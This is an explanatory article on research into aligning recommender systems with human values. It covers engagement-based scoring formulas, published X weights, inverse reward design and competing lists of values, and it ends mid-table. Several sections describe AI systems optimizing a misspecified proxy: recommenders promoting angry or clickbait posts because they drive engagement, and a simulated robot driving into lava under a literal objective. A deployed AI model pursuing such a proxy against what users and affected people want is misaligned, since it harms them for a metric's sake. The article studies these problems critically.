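# Aligning recommender systems with human values: the research agenda and what came of it

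## What does a recommender system optimize, and why is that a problem?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually without a search query. Recommenders choose the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs in a Spotify playlist and many of the products people see on Amazon. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and social media companies followed mostly in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Most social media recommenders order items by predicted engagement. Engagement means anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching.

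What people click on can differ from what they value, meaning what a person or group considers important in life. Between about 2021 and 2024, researchers from universities, companies and civil society tried to build recommenders that would serve human values more directly.

### From candidates to a feed

A large platform holds billions of posts, too many for a computer to make a careful prediction about each one every time somebody opens the app. Companies therefore use a fast, rough step to pick a small set of candidates, often a few hundred, and a slower model to rank only those.

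X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed. According to X (2026), the system first collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. It then adds posts from other accounts by converting the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted words. For each remaining post, a neural network predicts how likely the user is to take each of a range of actions, such as liking it, replying, reposting it, lingering on it, or blocking the author. The system combines those predictions into one score per post, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and sorts the posts by score. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and gore. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by JOPR that walks through the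 code, counted a few thousand candidates per request, of which the ranking keeps 50 and the user is shown 35, with the other 15 held as spares for posts the last check removes.

Facebook's feed works in much the same way. Meta, its owner, lists thousands of input signals and more than 100 prediction models, whose outputs feed into a single "relevance score" for each post.

The predictions come almost entirely from past behavior. As Narayanan describes it, the model predicts how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. Engineers add very little of their own judgment about what content is good. If people like you have commented on angry posts, the model will predict that you will comment on the next one.

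### The scoring formula

The step that turns many predictions into one number is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action)

Engineers often call this the "value model", but "scoring formula" is clearer, because the weights reflect how much the company cares about each action and need not reflect anything the user values.

In this example with invented figures, a company is choosing which of three posts to put at the top of a feed, and it gives a click a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5.

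| Post | Probability of a click | Probability of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an angry political post | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.80 |
| B: a how-to guide | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30 |
| C: a friend's photo | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.50 |

The order is A, C, B. (Real probabilities are far lower. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.) The how-to guide comes last on both predictions, so it stays at the bottom under any positive weights, and the angry post stays at the top. To get a different order, the company has to add something to the sum, such as a score for the post's quality, a prediction of how the user would answer a survey about it, or a prediction of a negative action. Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance that the user will hide post A and no chance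 that they will hide the other two, and the company weights hiding at −30. Post A then loses 0.60 and drops to last place.

Real formulas have many more terms, and some actions count far more than others. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, as Narayanan noted in a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. If a retweet had a weight of 1, a like had 0.5, a reply 27, and a reply that the author answered 75, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research center at New York University. On 13 August 2026 X added its working weights to the public code, and copying a post's link weighed 40 times as much as liking it, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

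JOPR lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and −234 for reporting a post. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, and the formula does not include the likes and reports a post has already received. Many people wrongly concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a very large weight to affect the order of posts at all.

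The weights also change over time. Mick, a user who comments on the releases in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December.

### Why companies rank by engagement

A company may want advertising revenue, contented users, or a reputation for healthy debate. A program can't use these goals directly to decide which of three posts to put first on one person's screen, because nobody can trace, say, next year's revenue back to that choice. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for these goals. The company can observe it immediately for every post, at no extra cost.

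Company leaders usually care most about retention, which is whether users keep coming back, measured for example by the number of people active each day. According to Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement*, a summary of what platforms have learned, individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while leaders would give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention.

Ranking by engagement appears to raise retention. The evidence comes from holdout groups, users whom a company keeps on an older or altered system to measure the effect of a change. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several of these platforms had kept some users on feeds that showed posts roughly from newest to oldest. Those users spent much less time on the platform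 and came back less often, and the gap lasted for months or years.

Twitter is the best documented case. When the company introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it left some users on the old feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a control group of this kind, made up of 1% of all accounts worldwide, whose feeds showed posts and retweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) compared chronological and ranked feeds using data from November 2021. Cunningham and colleagues, citing this work, report that the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A slightly larger share of those posts was mildly abusive, but the group saw less abuse overall because it saw fewer posts.

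The 38% figure measures use, not whether the people who saw more posts were glad of it. It also doesn't isolate engagement as the cause, because the ranked feeds in such experiments also contain quality scores and other terms. The size of the effect depends on the test. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site had fallen by only 3% after ten days, though it was still falling when the test ended.

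The workshop participants thought that people were more likely to return after longer, more deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author. This is one reason to weight a comment above a click. But finding the weights that maximize retention takes many large, slow experiments, and the companies have no agreed method for it.

### Why behavior is a poor guide to what people value

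A recommender that learns from people's behavior also learns from their lapses in self-control, when they do things they would not choose on reflection. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video, then regrets it. Companies know that such signals are crude. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched, rather than on thumbs-up ratings or survey answers, because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data.

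People also act without knowing what they will get. They click on an article before reading it, so a click can only reflect what they expected from the headline. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) therefore prefer judgments that people make afterwards, with more information. For instance, they suggest showing users a summary of their past month on the platform and asking how well it matches their goals.

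A user's action can also be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a singer at the Grammys, and who might like the awards, the singer or the dress. Similarly, a comment on post A in the example above might express agreement or fury, or correct the facts, but the formula adds the same amount in each case.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they disliked them. Many of the workshop participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality metrics, which rate an item regardless of who views it, for example on whether it is spam or clickbait. They described the effect as large but not universal, and thought it was stronger for political and health content.

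But people do not always want something better than what they click on. Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as scams and misleading headlines, from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, bad language and partisan attacks. Both get a lot of engagement. Low-quality content tends to drive users away in the end, so a company has a commercial reason to reduce it. Sensitive content tends to keep users, and platforms that asked them directly have often been disappointed to find that they quite like it. Neither surveys alone nor the company's interest in retention will therefore reduce it.

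### From clicks to watch time

Clickbait belongs to the first kind, and companies have fought it the longest. Early recommenders showed people the items they were most likely to click, which rewarded publishers for headlines that promised more than the article delivered. Sexualized thumbnails spread on YouTube for the same reason.

Companies first tried to fix the problem by finding a better proxy than clicks. Yahoo and Facebook began to use dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back, on the theory that people leave a disappointing article quickly. In 2012, YouTube began to rank videos by watch time as well as clicks. YouTube reported that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Later, Facebook and others paid people to label examples of clickbait and trained classifiers on the labels. Stray and colleagues judge this approach more effective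 than simple measures like dwell time.

They also see a general pattern in which designers notice a problem, define it, collect labeled examples, and adjust the ranking, usually after the problem has spread. The repair can also cause a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, because compulsive viewing raises watch time.

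### Four things a company can maximize

Critics often say that platforms "maximize engagement". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could refer to any of four levels of decision.

| Level | What people use it for | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Judging the whole company or a large team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal | Judging a team's work over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout group | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
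| Launch decision | Deciding after a test of 1 to 2 weeks whether to release a change | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Scoring formula | Ordering posts for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

The levels can conflict, mostly because they cover different time spans. Facebook once removed several quality terms from the formula for a random group of users. The most important of these terms reduced clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Someone making a launch decision on the early figures would have dropped the quality terms, even though a long-term retention goal favored keeping them. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the rank of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after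 three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of the holdout group.

A company can sincerely aim for long-term retention while its staff pursue short-term engagement, particularly if their pay depends on it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research center, reports that companies often tie employees' performance reviews and incentives to engagement metrics. Changing the weights in the formula may then achieve little, because the next round of launch decisions will push the system back toward short-term engagement.

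Some effects are not captured at any of the four levels. A test compares users who get a change with users who do not, and that works only if the change does not affect the second group. Narayanan argues that if a ranking change makes a country's politics more bitter, it affects both groups, as well as people who never use the platform. The comparison may then show no difference.

### Aligned with whom?

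AI researchers use "value alignment" for the problem of making a system act in line with the values of the person or group it works for. A recommender works for several groups at once. Stray and colleagues define the problem for recommenders as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, the system's designers, and society. The stakeholders, or people the system affects, also include creators whose work it promotes or demotes and people who never use it.

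Their interests differ even in the three-post example. The company gains most, at least this week, from putting the angry political post first, and the post's author also wants it there. The user might prefer the friend's photo, or the how-to guide if a tap is leaking, and the friend would like the photo to be seen. The people the political post attacks have an interest in how many others read it, even if they never see it themselves.

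More accurate predictions would not settle this. Even a perfect forecast of what each user will click, or be glad to have seen, leaves out other people the system affects, and somebody has to decide how much their interests count. Stray and colleagues give the example of driving directions that route traffic through a quiet neighborhood. The drivers get home sooner and have no complaint about the app, but the residents have to live with the extra traffic.

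## What did the researchers who wanted value-aligned recommenders propose?

### How the agenda formed

Part of the agenda began among people worried about far more powerful AI. Vendrov and Nixon wrote their 2019 post, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. They argued that work on recommenders would also help to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Both problems require ways to learn what people want from limited feedback and to resist attempts to game the system. Recommenders already had billions of users, so researchers could quickly find out whether an idea worked.

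Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving alignment for recommenders might solve 1 to 10% of alignment for AGI, though Vendrov had "very low confidence" in the figures. They also warned that a company that can reduce the anger in a feed can also increase it, and that success with recommenders might make the public too trusting of later AI. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was weak.

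Jonathan Stray worked on this at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with about 100 member organizations from industry, universities, civil society and the media. In April 2020, Stray's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* described a project to document the metrics that companies' AI systems optimize. Stray called giving today's systems the right goals "narrow alignment", and thought it much easier than aligning AGI because people can watch how existing systems behave. In a longer paper that November, *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) proposed that companies involve the affected community, choose a well-being metric with it, and use that metric both to rank items and to judge teams, which might lead a team to drop algorithmic ranking.

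In September 2020 the Partnership on AI brought together 40 researchers, product managers, journalists and policy experts. Stray's account of the workshop, *Beyond Engagement*, makes five recommendations: build better user controls, standardize survey questions, pay users for regular feedback, rank whole feeds instead of single items, and let other organizations offer their own feeds. Participants who ran recommenders reported that only 1 or 2% of their users adjusted a control. Better controls alone would not be enough, because nearly everyone would still get the default ranking.

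The 2021 paper combined these two lines of work. Stray wrote it with Steven Adler, also of the Partnership; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI alignment researcher at Berkeley; and Vendrov and Nixon, whose employer had kept their names off earlier versions.

### Identify, operationalize, adjust

Stray and colleagues started from what companies already did. They collected cases from Facebook, Twitter, Spotify, a Dutch news publisher and others, and found a common three-step pattern. Clickbait shows how it works.

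The designers begin by identifying a concept. For example, they notice that people open videos with misleading titles and soon leave, so they define "clickbait". Next they operationalize the concept, which means finding a repeatable procedure for recognizing instances of it. This is usually a classifier, trained on labeled examples, that estimates how likely each new item is to be clickbait. Finally, they adjust the recommender. They can add the concept to the training objective, favor changes that reduce clickbait when deciding what to launch, or remove or demote likely clickbait during ranking.

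A fourth post, added to the earlier example with invented figures, shows how the last option works. Post D has a misleading headline, a 0.60 probability of a click and a 0.03 probability of a comment. Its score is 0.60 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.75, just behind the angry political post. If the classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being clickbait and the company weights that at −0.6, its score falls by 0.54 to 0.21, below the how-to guide.

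Companies have used the same steps to promote things they want. Spotify was concerned that a few stars take most of the attention, and its staff defined a playlist as "fair" if it contains artists at different levels of popularity. Somebody else might have defined fairness by country or genre, which would have produced a different ranking.

Stray and colleagues accept that the method works, but they object that most repairs come late and that the method cannot keep up with billions of people in millions of communities. Each problem takes months or years of user research, labeling and training. The designers also have to notice a problem before anyone can start on it, so problems that affect them and their friends get attention first, and the designers decide what counts as a problem based on their own moral views. A better classifier does not remove this bias, because it enters before anyone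 has labeled an example.

### Four directions

The paper proposes four research directions, one of which is to find useful measures of alignment. Governments already use surveys and statistics to track well-being, and development economists have measures of agency, meaning people's ability to pursue their own goals. Standard tests for each kind of recommender would let researchers compare systems.

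Another proposal is participation, which would give users and other stakeholders a role in designing and running the system and a way to raise problems the designers missed. It most directly addresses the complaint about who notices which problems.

Stray and colleagues also want recommenders to learn values by interacting with users. They say the problem is smallest where people state what they want, as in search and shopping, and greatest in passive designs such as endless feeds and autoplay. A fixed set of labels can't keep up with what each user wants, so they suggest ongoing exchanges in which the system asks questions and the user corrects it. They borrow from alignment research on active reward learning, in which a system chooses the questions whose answers would teach it most.

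The fourth direction is to rely on informed, deliberative judgments. Many people, for example, say they watch more television than they endorse in retrospect. Stray and colleagues suggest a monthly usage summary. Vendrov and Nixon's 2019 post had already proposed one, and would also have users state how they want to divide their time between topics such as politics and sports. Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to follow a user's "extrapolated volition", an AI alignment term for what the user would want with more information and time to think. Political philosophers and bioethicists have separately argued for giving more weight to considered judgments.

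### Treating the written objective as evidence

The most technical idea that the 2021 paper takes from AI alignment is inverse reward design. Designers make mistakes when they write down what a machine should maximize. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that the machine treat the written objective as evidence of what the designer wants, and take into account the situations the designer had in mind.

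In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, so the objective has no sensible penalty for it, and a robot that follows the objective literally may drive through lava. But an objective that penalizes lava would have produced the same behavior as one that ignores it on every map the engineer considered, so the robot should regard both as possible.

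The mathematical model assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the training environment:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in training)

The expected true reward is what the designer would gain, on average, from a robot following the written objective in the training environment. The number β reflects how good the designer is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule reverses the formula to give a probability for each possible true objective. The robot draws a sample of plausible objectives and picks the path that does best under the worst of them.

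Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the objective literally. All the methods did worse when the robot saw the terrain through a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, which could mistake lava for a target. A drawback of the robot's caution is that it also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers thought that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important.

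For a recommender, the written objective is the scoring formula. Suppose engineers set the weight for watching a video when users have to press play, and the company later makes videos start automatically. The old weight now rewards videos that users didn't choose to play. With inverse reward design, the system would treat that weight as poor evidence about autoplaying videos, and would rank them cautiously or ask the engineers.

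Stray and colleagues suggested using inverse reward design this way but did not test it. The method also recovers only what the designer intended, so if a company really wants the angry political post at the top of the feed, inverse reward design will help keep it there.

### Inferring value from behavior

Smitha Milli, who had worked on inverse reward design, took a different approach during an internship at Twitter. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020), presented at a conference in March 2021, still uses behavioral data but changes how the recommender interprets them. It draws on measurement theory, which social scientists use to study things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers can't directly observe whether a user values a tweet either, but they can try to infer it from the clicks, replies and retweets it influences.

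The method needs an anchor, which is one action whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. Milli and colleagues chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody clicks it on something they value. They rejected the like button because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the anchor works. Users receive 1,000 notifications, and the model assumes that they value half of them. They click "See less often" on 50 and have also retweeted one of those 50 tweets. The 50 serve as a sample of the 500 notifications that users did not value, so the model estimates that people retweet about 2% of such tweets, or 10 of the 500. If users made 100 retweets in all, the other 90 retweets were of tweets they valued. A retweet therefore implies a 90% chance that the user valued the tweet.

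The full model does this for a dozen or so actions, using a diagram of which actions depend on which others. Milli and colleagues fitted it to three days of data on Twitter's algorithmic notifications, covering millions of users. A click implied a 65% chance of value and a reply 93%, while opting out of notifications implied no chance of value. The model also captured combinations of actions that a weighted sum would miss. A long session in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the user had opened the app from the notification, but 64% if the user was already in the app when they clicked it.

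Retweets were stronger evidence of value than replies, but the formula Twitter published in 2023 gave replies a much larger weight than retweets. The figures are not directly comparable, because that formula ranked the main feed and its weights also have to compensate for how rare an action is. Still, nobody could tell from such weights what Twitter thought its users valued.

The results depend heavily on the diagram. In an earlier version, a click implied only a 32% chance of value, and most other actions also appeared to be bad signs. Milli and colleagues found that people often clicked on a notification to see what it was before choosing "See less often". When they added that link to the diagram, the figure for a click doubled. The data support the link, but they found it by investigating results that seemed wrong, so the sensible ordering of actions in the final model is weaker evidence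 than if they had predicted it in advance.

Other assumptions had even less support. To estimate how often people click on things they value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. The method also assumes that users who don't value a tweet are equally likely to click "See less often" whether or not they retweet it. Someone who retweets a tweet to mock it and doesn't click the button will appear to have valued it.

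Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid:

- the available actions are rich enough to capture value
- users act for the reasons the designers suppose
- the actions relate to one another as expected
- the measure agrees with other measures, such as surveys
- using it has good consequences

They tested only the third. They reported no engagement figures, since those can't validate a measure of value that differs from engagement. But they also ran no survey or live test of the new ranking, so nobody knows whether users would have agreed with the model.

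In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues assume that people can say what they value if asked well, and that companies can collect enough answers from a fair cross-section of those affected. Milli and colleagues need no surveys, but they assume that one button means the same thing to everyone, and that designers can infer what most users value from the few who press it. Their measure also covers only the person who receives the notification, so someone attacked in a tweet has no influence on its score. A participatory process could at least ask that person. In both approaches, designers still make a moral choice, either when they define a concept like clickbait or when they pick the anchor.

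### The 2022 synthesis

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) sets out the agenda most fully. Its 21 authors included staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, and researchers from Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, Amsterdam and elsewhere. They listed relevant values and reviewed ways to measure them, design for them and support them through regulation.

When asked why they spoke of values rather than harms, which seemed more urgent, Stray and colleagues answered that applied ethics has long included a duty to do good as well as to avoid harm. They also made the practical argument that an optimizing system needs something to optimize. A rule against false news, for example, does not determine which true stories a recommender should show. This practical argument is hard to reject, but having to choose what to promote makes agreement more difficult.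 People who agree that a feed should not spread false health advice may disagree about how much political news it should contain.

The synthesis also expands the three steps into seven, using the example of a news app whose owner wants to make readers more tolerant by showing them a wider range of political views. The team would

1. study whether the change could backfire, since some people react badly to opposing views
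2. develop a metric, for instance by having raters judge whether a set of articles offers constructive contributions from several perspectives
3. compare designs, such as a new ranking or links to related articles
4. build the chosen one, which is costly here because diversity belongs to a whole list and not to a single article
5. test it, and negotiate with colleagues if engagement falls
6. set limits on how far later changes may reduce diversity
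7. keep checking the results, including whether readers have in fact become more tolerant

Stray had criticized Facebook in 2020 for publishing no evaluation of this last kind, after it changed its feed in the name of well-being.

The synthesis ends with eight open problems.

| Open problem | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Choosing values and settling trade-offs | Stakeholders have no agreed process for taking part |
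| Better measurements | Measures from social science may not fit a news feed or an advertising system |
| Controls that people want to use | No more than a few percent of users touch most controls |
| Feedback other than behavior | Companies predict survey answers, but have published almost no research on how |
| Long-term outcomes | Most algorithms optimize the immediate response, and the teams that watch longer-term results see only averages |
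| Effects on people | Researchers can't easily tell whether social media causes depression or depressed people use it more |
| Research with companies | Privacy, security, trade secrets and cost get in the way |
| Policy | Lawmakers and engineers use different terms for the same systems |

The problem of choosing values comes before the others. In the news example, the seven steps begin only after somebody has decided to pursue tolerance. In the journal version, published in June 2024, Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no process for asking stakeholders which values to prioritize.

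## Which human values were listed, and what do the lists leave out?

Appendix A of the 2022 synthesis lists 31 values to choose from, each with an interpretation, a possible way to measure it and a design that might promote it. The 2024 journal version adds entertainment, bringing the total to 32.

### How Stray and colleagues built their table

They began by merging four earlier compilations. One was a survey of AI ethics policy documents, which they drew on for values such as privacy, safety and accountability, and another was audience research by the BBC. The other two came from the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards: a collection of well-being metrics for AI and a process for designing systems ethically.

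Stray and colleagues supplemented these with the philosopher Shannon Vallor's "techno-moral virtues", the feminist ethic of care (which stresses responsibilities to particular people), and African philosophies that emphasize bonds between people. They also added by hand some known problems with recommenders, such as polarization.

About 40 people from the Partnership on AI's member organizations then commented on the draft. Each picked a type of recommender, such as social media or a news aggregator, and rated how important each value was for it. They discussed the values in small groups at a workshop, which Leibowicz, Sehat and colleagues describe in a November 2021 post, *If We Want Platforms to Think Beyond Engagement*. Stray and colleagues afterwards merged and edited the entries, left the ratings out of the table and chose not to rank the values.

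Here are six of the rows in condensed form.

| Value | Interpretation | Example indicator | Example design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Users can choose what they see and how the platform shares what they create | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed" | Controls for the recommender |
| Inspiration, awe | Users see content that inspires, motivates or guides them | A psychological scale of how inspired people feel and how much they want to act on it | Raising posts that a classifier identifies as inspiring |
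| Tolerance, constructive discourse | A wide range of political groups can express their ideas and take part in public life | Measures of polarization | More ideological diversity, or a preference for civil conversations |
| Labor | People have meaningful and secure work | A questionnaire on how meaningful people find their work | Showing users jobs they would want |
| Tradition, history | Heritage and shared practices survive as a common good | Percentage of locally produced content | Promoting cultural events |
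| Progress | People can freely pursue economic, social and cultural development | The UN Human Development Index | None that the authors knew of |

Some rows are much closer to being usable than others. A team that cares about inspiration could start with an existing questionnaire and classifier, while one that cares about progress would have a national statistic but no design.

### The BBC's 14 values

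The BBC developed its list by asking its audience. Kerlin (2021), a BBC researcher who also worked on the synthesis, describes 20 in-depth interviews, five focus groups and more than 500 survey responses, all from people aged 16 to 34. Kerlin said in an interview with Strickler, *Lianne Kerlin on moving to a world beyond consumption*, that the work took 18 months. The 14 resulting values were achieving goals, being inspired, being safe and well, belonging to a group, connecting with others, exploring the world, expressing myself, having impact, growing myself, having autonomy, having stability, pursuing pleasure, receiving recognition, and understanding myself.

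Kerlin links each value to a psychological need and to questions for designers. Under "being safe and well", for example, Kerlin asks how they could design for well-being over attention, and suggests cues that prompt people to stop binge-watching. People's priorities change with their stage of life. Achieving goals matters more during exams or a job hunt, so a recommender that learned someone's priorities only once would soon be out of date.

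Seven rows of Appendix A quote the BBC research, including those on connection, recognition and personal growth. The BBC's list consists mostly of things that people want for themselves, and it includes nothing about whether the news in a feed is true.

### Schwartz's circle

Psychologists have been making lists of values for much longer. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a list by Shalom Schwartz, whose current theory has 19 basic values in four groups.

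| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, pleasure | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power over resources, public image | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Personal security, a secure society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Being dependable, caring for those close to you, concern for equality and justice, protecting nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

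Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Researchers ask people how important each value is to them. Values that the same people tend to put first are neighbors on the circle, and values that seldom go together are on opposite sides. For instance, someone who gives high priority to achievement will tend to give lower priority to caring for others. Studies in many countries have found roughly the same pattern.

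Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose this theory because a recommender has to promote some values at the expense of others, and the circle shows which values are likely to conflict. They did not try to list every value, noting that another project had collected over 200,000 values, rights and duties. They argue that 19 broad values are enough if most specific ones fall under them.

Schwartz's circle of values describes how people's priorities tend to vary. A company can use it to see that promoting posts about ambition may crowd out posts about kindness, but not to decide how many of each to show. The list also covers only human motives, so it doesn't separately include privacy, transparency or accuracy, which people want from a recommender whatever motivates them.

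### Alexandria's 78 values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) responded to the number of competing lists by combining six of them. The six were Appendix A, three classic lists from psychology, and lists from two studies of particular social networks. They built a browser extension that lets people raise or lower posts on X according to the values they choose.

| Source | Values | Where the values came from |
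|---|---|---|
| Appendix A | 31 | Earlier compilations and about 40 experts |
| Rokeach Value Survey | 36 | Several hundred sources, including 100 city residents, and a list of 555 personality traits |
| Hofstede's cultural dimensions | 14 | More than 100,000 questionnaires completed at IBM |
| Maslow's hierarchy of needs | 8 | Mainly clinical practice |
| Reddit community values | 29 | 212 members of 627 Reddit communities |
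| Value creation on Weibo, a Chinese social network | 28 | 570 posts by tourism organizations and 3,137 responses |

The researchers removed values that a post cannot express, values that nobody could identify from a single post, and matters of personal taste. This left 111 values. To find duplicates, they had a language model label posts from the feeds of 100 X users, and merged values that tended to appear in the same posts (a correlation of at least 0.6). The final library has 78.

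Seventeen rows of Appendix A appear by name in the library. Kolluri and colleagues count only 10, apparently because they credit some of the others, including mental health and duty, to the Weibo study. The 14 rows missing from the library include privacy, control, fairness and accountability. Their omission is a serious loss because these values concern what the platform does, and nobody can promote them by choosing different posts.

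Some of the values that were kept changed meaning. In Appendix A, diversity mainly means that citizens get their information from a range of sources, but in Alexandria it means "appreciating and respecting cultural differences", which a single post can do. Similarly, Stray and colleagues wanted platforms to protect mental health and discourage unhealthy amounts of use, while Alexandria scores posts on whether they promote psychological well-being. A post urging people to get more sleep could score highly even if the user had already spent an unhealthy amount of time on the platform.

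Kolluri and colleagues tested the library with 257 X users in the United States. They gave 44 people all 78 values and everyone else one of the six lists. Of the people given a single list, 84 named values they found missing. Two researchers independently searched the full library for those values and agreed that 55 of the 84 people had a match. Even for this American sample, the library still lacked values such as "great wealth accumulation", queerness and allyship.

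The test also showed that people's stated priorities depend on the list they are given. Participants could weight each value from −1 to 1. Those with a single short list gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50, and those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more choice picked more precise values, such as "broadminded" or "tolerance". That may be right, but a company could still change what its users appear to value by changing the list.

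### Means, ends and weak indicators

Appendix A mixes things people want for their own sake with things they want as a means to something else. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that ethicists often treat respect for autonomy, doing good, and justice as basic, and that privacy, control, transparency, and accountability seem to matter largely because they serve these. Well-being poses a different problem because it has its own row in the table but also covers many of the other values.

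When a list of values mixes means with ends, a company that measures its progress on each item can make small procedural changes look like large gains. For example, it could add a "why am I seeing this?" button, a settings page and an appeals form, and report improvements in transparency, control and accountability, even if users had no more say over their lives than before.

Many of the indicators are also poor measures of the values they accompany:

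- For usefulness, the first indicator is long-term retention, which companies were already pursuing.
- For safety, which includes not being bullied online, it is whether people think that most others can be trusted.
- For tradition, it is the share of locally produced content. A new advertising jingle would count if a local studio made it, and a recording of an immigrant community's folk songs might not.
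- For progress, it is the Human Development Index, which combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income. No change to a feed would show up in it.

The indicator for control, the statement "I feel in control of my news feed", has a subtler flaw. Stray and colleagues took it from a study they also cite as finding that fake controls can make users more satisfied. They add that users may not notice even large effects of controls that work. A platform could therefore improve its score by adding a slider that does nothing, and adding a slider with a large effect could leave the score unchanged.

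The table can still be useful despite these problems, because the authors offer the indicators only as examples. But designers can't easily give a value as much weight as engagement if they have no good way to measure it.

### Whose values are missing?

Creators have a stake in several rows, such as freedom of expression and fairness, but no row covers their livelihoods. The labor row is about showing users suitable job advertisements, not about musicians whose income depends on getting into playlists. Stray and colleagues do note in their text that a streaming service must give less popular artists enough exposure to make staying worthwhile.

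The lists cover people who don't use the platform less well. The paper mentions that a recommender can send crowds to a formerly obscure place. Some of the paper's indicators, such as voter turnout and carbon footprints, cover more than users, but none would show a company that residents were unhappy about the crowds.

The best evidence of a cultural gap is in the journal version, where Stray and colleagues report that almost all the workshop participants were based in the United States. Of the 29 who gave their affiliation, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. The participants did not see progress, labor, duty, tradition or environmental sustainability as particularly relevant to online platforms. Stray and colleagues say the importance of these values varies considerably between cultures, so a workshop in Lagos or Jakarta might have put some of them first.

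The authors had expected this bias, so they added care ethics and African and other traditions. These additions had a limited effect. The African idea of ubuntu, that a person is a person through other people, appears in the row on care, compassion and empathy. The indicator for that row is a questionnaire in which people rate their own empathy, with items such as "I find it easy to put myself in somebody else's shoes". It measures a personality trait rather than the relationships that ubuntu is about.

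Alexandria's Chinese source does not fill the gap either. It came from conversations between tourism organizations and their followers and contributed values such as "asking for a better deal".

### A conflict worked through: dieting videos

Stray and colleagues give many examples of conflicts between values. In the hardest, a user with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, refuse the request if it can infer the disorder from the user's behavior and research indicates that such videos make the disorder worse.

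The table supports both answers. Liberty means users should be able to pursue their own good in their own way, and control means they should be able to choose what they see. Mental and physical health support the opposite answer. Privacy counts against making the inference at all, since the authors think it suggests a platform should not try to work out whether somebody has a disease, even when early help would be useful. The platform has at least four options, and each sacrifices a value on the list.

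| What the platform does | Values it serves | Values it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
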